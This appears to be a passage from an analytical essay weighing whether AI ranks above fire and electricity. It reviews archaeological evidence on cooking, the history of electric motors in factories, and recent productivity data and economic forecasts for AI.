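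deBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, answers that progress has slowed since about 1970, drawing on the economist Robert Gordon. Someone transported from 1910 to 1960 would be amazed by the plumbing, refrigerators, cars and electric light in ordinary homes. Someone who went from 1960 to 2010 would find most of it familiar. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that progress always accelerates. It does less damage to Alexander, whose 15% already allows for the slowdown. DeBoer adds that, on Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s or the 1910s had as much cause to think their times extraordinary. They did, and they were right, since they were living through industrialisation and electrification.

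Both essays are about what to expect before looking at AI itself. Alexander remarks that the chance of being born in Los Angeles is only 0.05%, but that someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. DeBoer's principle is a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring that evidence when it comes.

Alexander doesn't mention Pichai either, but Pichai had thought about the problem. Fridman's question made him wonder about "recency bias", which leads sports fans to call the current star the greatest ever. He recalled that after an operation two years earlier, he had thought about the patients who went through surgery before anaesthesia, and anaesthesia had seemed to him the greatest invention of all. He still concluded "from first principles" that AI would be bigger, because of its speed, its lack of a clear limit and its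 ability to create.

Those principles may be enough to rank AI above fire and electricity, but they are much less convincing as support for the bolder claim that AI outranks everything humanity will ever work on. If progress continues, most of it is still to come, so by Alexander's way of counting, the greatest invention probably is too. Pichai could reply that AI deserves the credit for later technologies because it will invent them, but by the same reasoning electricity deserves the credit for AI.

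## What the records of fire, electricity and AI show

Archaeologists study early fire through burnt bones and the shape of human teeth. Economists can follow electricity through more than a century of factory and household records, but they have about four years of data on generative AI, counting from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| | Fire | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Diet, probably the human body, and later every craft that needs heat | Lighting, factories, housework and communication | Software, some office work and some research, so far |
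| How fast | Over hundreds of thousands of years | A little over 40 years from the first power stations to half of American homes | Mass use within four years, with little measurable effect on the whole economy |
| For how many | Everyone | More than nine in ten people | More than a billion people |
| How we know | Anatomy, burnt remains, studies of raw diets | Censuses, factory records, field trials | Official statistics, company data, tests of AI systems |

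### Fire

Charles Darwin thought fire was probably humanity's greatest discovery apart from language. In *Human adaptation to the control of fire* (2010), the Harvard biological anthropologist Richard Wrangham and his co-author Carmody argue that cooking gave our ancestors more energy from the same food, and that humans then evolved to depend on cooked food.

Cooking makes starch and protein easier to digest, so the small intestine absorbs more of them. Bacteria in the large intestine use up much of the energy in whatever is left. In patients whose small intestine empties into an external bag, researchers found that cooking raised the energy available from starchy foods by 12% to 35%, and from egg protein by 45% to 78%. An animal that eats cooked food can manage with smaller teeth and a smaller gut. Gut and brain tissue both take a lot of energy to maintain, so a smaller gut leaves more energy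 for a larger brain.

Studies of living people support the claim that humans now depend on cooking. Human intestines are only about 60% of the size expected for a primate of our weight. In a German survey of 513 people on long-term raw diets, about half of the women who ate nothing cooked had stopped menstruating, probably because they were short of energy. The participants had blenders and farmed produce from all over the world, so living on raw wild food would presumably have been even harder. People who choose such diets may differ from everyone else in other ways, but Wrangham and Carmody know of no human population that has ever lived on raw wild food.

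It is much less clear when this dependence began. Wrangham and Carmody suggest it began with *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that appeared nearly two million years ago. It had smaller back teeth than any earlier human relative and, judging by its ribcage, a smaller gut. Its brain averaged 849 cubic centimetres, compared with 601 in *Homo habilis*. It was also poorly built for climbing, and Wrangham and Carmody doubt that it could have slept on the ground among lions and sabre-toothed cats without a fire.

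The archaeological record is hard to reconcile with such an early date. Part of the dispute is over words, since Sandgathe (2017), in *Identifying and Describing Pattern and Process in the Evolution of Hominin Use*, points out that researchers first need to define "controlled" and "habitual" use. Picking up a burning branch after a lightning strike takes much less skill than keeping a fire alive through a wet season, and lighting one at will takes more skill again. The oldest good evidence for each of these is very different in age:

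- **Using fire.** Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, found burnt bones in a South African layer between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old. They lay deep inside the cave, where a wildfire is an unlikely cause. However, they are the bones of small animals, mostly left by owls, so they are evidence of a fire on the cave floor and not of a meal.
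- **Keeping fire.** At Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, people seem to have returned to the same hearths about 800,000 years ago.
- **Making fire.** At Barnham in England, archaeologists found baked soil about 415,000 years old, cracked flint axes and two pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck. Pyrite is rare in the area, so someone probably brought it there. Nature Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (2025) puts the previous record at 50,000 years.

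Traces of fire become common only from about 400,000 years ago. At one French cave, excavators have recovered more than half a million flints and bones, and none of the burnt ones is older than that. *Man the Fat Hunter* concludes that *Homo erectus* used fire in a few places but not regularly. If so, regular cooking came more than a million years too late to explain the small teeth of *Homo erectus*.

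Wrangham's defenders can reply that fires leave little behind. Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, counts some hundreds of sites between two and one million years old. At most five preserve evidence of burning, and he thinks it remarkable that any do. Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, detected fire at an Israeli site that had no visible signs of it, so methods also matter. But missing evidence can't establish that *Homo erectus* cooked every day, and there are other explanations for its anatomy. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* cites experiments in which cutting up food with stone tools reduced the chewing it required, and suggests that people first kept fires to preserve meat and guard it from other animals. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution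 Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* argues that brains began to grow before there is good evidence of cooking.

Wrangham has become cautious about the date. Wrangham (2017), in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic*, says no solution is satisfactory yet, because a late date leaves the weak jaws of early humans unexplained. Gowlett seems to me essentially right that modern humans need cooked food and that the open question is when that need began.

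Fire also had uses beyond cooking. About 80,000 years ago, Neanderthals in Germany made pitch, a glue for attaching handles to tools, by heating tree bark for hours at a controlled temperature. Pottery and metalworking came much later. Gowlett notes that fire survives, hidden, in the internal combustion engine, and much of the world's electricity still comes from burning coal and gas. According to *Burn Selection*, people developed more fire technologies in recent millennia than in the millions of years before. But *Use it or lose it* reports that several human groups have lost the ability to make fire within the last few hundred years.

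### Electricity

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), lists three characteristics of such technologies: they spread widely, prompt many further innovations, and keep improving. As a result, they add significantly to productivity growth for many years.

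Economists usually measure that contribution with total factor productivity, or TFP, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If a factory makes 3% more chairs with the same workers and equipment, its TFP has risen by 3%. If it makes 3% more because the owner bought extra machines, output per worker has risen but TFP may not have.

By either measure, electricity was disappointing for a long time. Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1899 only about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took until the 1920s to reach half, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, and electricity didn't noticeably raise productivity growth until then.

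The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if that meant moving materials up and down the building.

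The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else alone. That saved some fuel, but the larger gain came when factories gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single floor, and run only the ones they needed. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930 and concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

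Owners had good reasons to wait. Suppose an old steam factory costs $10 a chair to run and a new electric one would cost $7, but repaying the loan for the new building adds $5 a chair. Switching would therefore cost the owner $2 more per chair. Rebuilding makes sense only when the old factory begins to wear out or the new one gets cheaper. David thought the main cause of the delay was that too many old factories were still serviceable.

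The gains came in the 1920s, when TFP in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the 1910s. David attributed roughly half of that increase to the new motors, because productivity growth rose more in the industries that installed more of them. The estimate is rough, because those industries may also have been modernising in other ways, and the 1910s, which included a world war, were a low starting point.

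Homes followed a similar path. About 35% of American homes had electricity in 1920 and 68% in 1930, when only one farm in ten had it. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David draws from this history the general idea of "general purpose engines", which bring little benefit until a whole way of working has formed around them.

Modern trials of household electricity fit this idea well. In rural Kenya, Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered randomly chosen communities subsidised connections to the grid. Over the next few years they found no meaningful improvement in the connected households' income, health or education. These families used very little electricity, probably because they could afford few appliances. In El Salvador, however, Manuel Barron and Maximo Torero gave randomly chosen households discounts on a connection and found that young children had fewer respiratory infections.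 Families burned less kerosene, and indoor smoke particles overnight fell by about two-thirds. Taryn Dinkelman's non-randomised study of South Africa found that more women took paid work within five years of electrification, apparently because they spent less time on housework.

The Kenya trial measured what one more connection does for a poor family within a few years. It compared homes with and without a connection, but everyone in it lived in a country that already had electric hospitals, water pumps and phone networks. The results therefore don't show that electricity matters little, and nobody can run a trial on what electricity as a whole did for Kenya.

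### AI since 2022

AI has spread much faster than electricity did. AI Mode alone passed a billion monthly users a year after its launch. But people already owned the phones and computers they needed to use it, whereas houses had to be wired for electricity. Carollo and colleagues think AI already has all three characteristics of a general-purpose technology. They also report that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, which makes a billion users weaker evidence of economic change.

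AI's effect on the whole economy has been small so far. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find that American productivity growth has risen in recent years but that most of the rise began before generative AI spread. Growth in a single quarter is weak evidence either way. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 but was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

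The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), however, reports that output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% since 2010. Across the whole economy, it rose by 2.17%, compared with an average of 1.22%.

The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but they each produce about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector makes up roughly 7% of the economy. Growing six points faster than usual would have added about 0.4 points to national productivity growth, a little under half of the national speed-up. But the sector includes data centres, which employ few people and contain a lot of expensive equipment, so building more of them raises output per worker even if nobody has found a better way to work.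 The TFP figures would help to separate the effect of more equipment from that of better ways of working. The St. Louis Fed says only that AI-driven gains are possible.

Companies increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), although the effect isn't clear in national data. Executives have a reason to tell investors that expensive software is working. They could still be right, since real gains at a few firms can be too small to notice in a national total.

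Peter McCrory, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, explains the gap much as David does. He said at Harvard in September that firms first have to reorganise their data and give AI systems the background information they need, which costs money before it saves any (reported by 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*). He estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, based on the time people save on tasks they already do with Anthropic's models. Anthropic sells those models, and the time saved becomes extra output only if workers do something useful with it.

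The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main studies. One found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to other workers. Another found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no greater at firms that had adopted AI, which would be surprising if AI were the cause. A third found that the mix of occupations in the United States had barely changed. Unemployment was still only 4.1% in September. Some young workers have probably lost opportunities to AI, but nobody has shown how many.

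AI's most impressive results so far are in research. Carollo and colleagues mention the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. They also cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and the use of AI coding tools to speed up AI research itself. In medicine, a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do.

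These results matter a great deal for Pichai's best argument, that AI can invent things, which electricity can't do. But the results hardly affect economic statistics, because a proof has no price and an earlier diagnosis mostly benefits the patient in ways that GDP doesn't include.

### What the forecasts imply

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low forecast of AI's effect. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* breaks it down into four numbers. He assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of the economy, that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks, that it would cut costs on these by 27%, and that labour's share of the value was 53.5%. Multiplying the four gives a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

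Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula that year and got 0.68 points a year. Each input is at most about three times as large as Acemoglu's, but multiplying them gives a result ten times as large.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the "modest" scenario, 0.51 in the "substantial" one and 2.10 in the "extreme" one. GDP ends up 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% higher, respectively, than it would be without AI. It rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more when AI makes investment profitable. Unemployment reaches 4.6% in the substantial scenario and nearly 12% in the extreme one, according to Axios'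 *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

For comparison, David's work suggests that electricity added about 2.5 points a year in American manufacturing during the 1920s. Manufacturing was roughly a quarter of the economy, so that comes to about 0.6 points for the whole economy, ignoring any gains elsewhere. Aghion and Bunel use a higher figure, 1.3 points a year, based on Europe's experience in the same decade. The table shows how much larger output would be if each rate continued for 10 or 40 years.

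| Extra growth a year | Where the figure comes from | After 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu's forecast | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.51 points | Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 5.2% | 23% |
| 0.6 points | Electricity, from American factories | 6.2% | 27% |
| 0.68 points | Aghion and Bunel's forecast | 7.0% | 31% |
| 1.3 points | Electricity, from Europe | 14% | 68% |
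| 2.10 points | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 23% | 130% |

None of these economists forecast 40 years ahead, so the last column only illustrates how much persistence matters. A technology that adds 0.51 points for 40 years raises living standards more than one that adds 1.3 points for only ten years.

AI would have to add between 0.6 and 1.3 points a year to match electricity's best decade. Acemoglu's forecast is about a ninth of the lower figure. Aghion and Bunel's just exceeds it, and the extreme scenario is well above both. The comparison puts AI at a disadvantage because the forecasts cover its first decade of wide use, while the 1920s were the fifth decade after the first power stations.

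National statistics have not contradicted Acemoglu since 2024, but they couldn't have, because an effect of 0.07 points a year is far too small to detect in figures that move by several points from one quarter to the next. His inputs are out of date, however. Karger and colleagues summarise him as arguing that most tasks AI could affect were of low value or not yet reliably automatable. Since then, AI systems have become able to complete much longer software tasks and to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Raising only the profitable share, from 23% to 50%, would double his forecast. I think his forecast will prove too low, though the national data don't yet support the larger ones.

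The optimists of 2023 haven't been proved right either. Economists at Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. American productivity grew about one percentage point faster than its long-run average in the year to mid-2026, but Carollo and colleagues' analysis suggests AI caused only a small part of the difference.

In a survey that Karger and colleagues published in March 2026, the typical economist expected AI to make substantial progress by 2030 and the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual medium-term forecasts. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical work by 2030, economists predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. That is far below the 15% growth by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, but it is 1.8 points above the usual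 long-run forecast of 1.7%, a bigger increase than either estimate for electricity. GDP growth and TFP growth aren't the same thing, but even economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth seem to accept that very capable AI could have as large an effect as electricity did.

They disagree mostly about what such AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it is coming. For example, Korinek and colleagues model how much AI's help with new ideas would raise labour productivity. They find a gain of well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because laboratories still need people to do physical work. This counts against the expectation that self-improving AI will transform growth within a few years. But they treat the result as a lower limit, because the model leaves out some ways better research could lead to more automation.

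### Where the measurements fail

Fire would rank very low by annual growth rate, so that measure clearly misses part of a technology's importance. Suppose cooking raised the energy people got from their food by half, and took 100,000 years to spread. That is an extra 0.0004% a year, less than a hundredth of Acemoglu's modest forecast for AI.

Better data wouldn't solve the problem. Economists can compare a factory before and after it installed motors, but no one can observe a human population that never had fire. The nearest substitute is studies of raw-food diets, whose subjects' bodies had already adapted to cooking. These studies can show that we now need fire, but they can't measure how much better off it made people who didn't yet need it. If Wrangham is right, fire also helped turn those people into a different species, an effect whose value no index of output can measure.

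AI is too new to rank against fire or electricity. In 1900 a careful economist would have ranked electricity well below steam, and would have been right about its effects so far. David's history is a good reason not to dismiss AI for its small effects on productivity in 2026, but it gives no reason to expect those effects to become large. Supersonic airliners also did little for productivity in their first few years, and never did much later.

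AI has had four years to change things if we count from ChatGPT, or nearly nine if we count from January 2018, when Pichai first made his comparison and Google was already using AI in many of its products. Electricity had had little effect nine years after the first power stations. By either count, then, AI is at a stage when electricity's records would have been no guide to what followed.

Korinek and colleagues say that AI's small effects so far could mean either that it will never change the economy very much or that it is at the beginning of a much larger change. In their model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the productivity figures needed to tell them apart don't exist yet.
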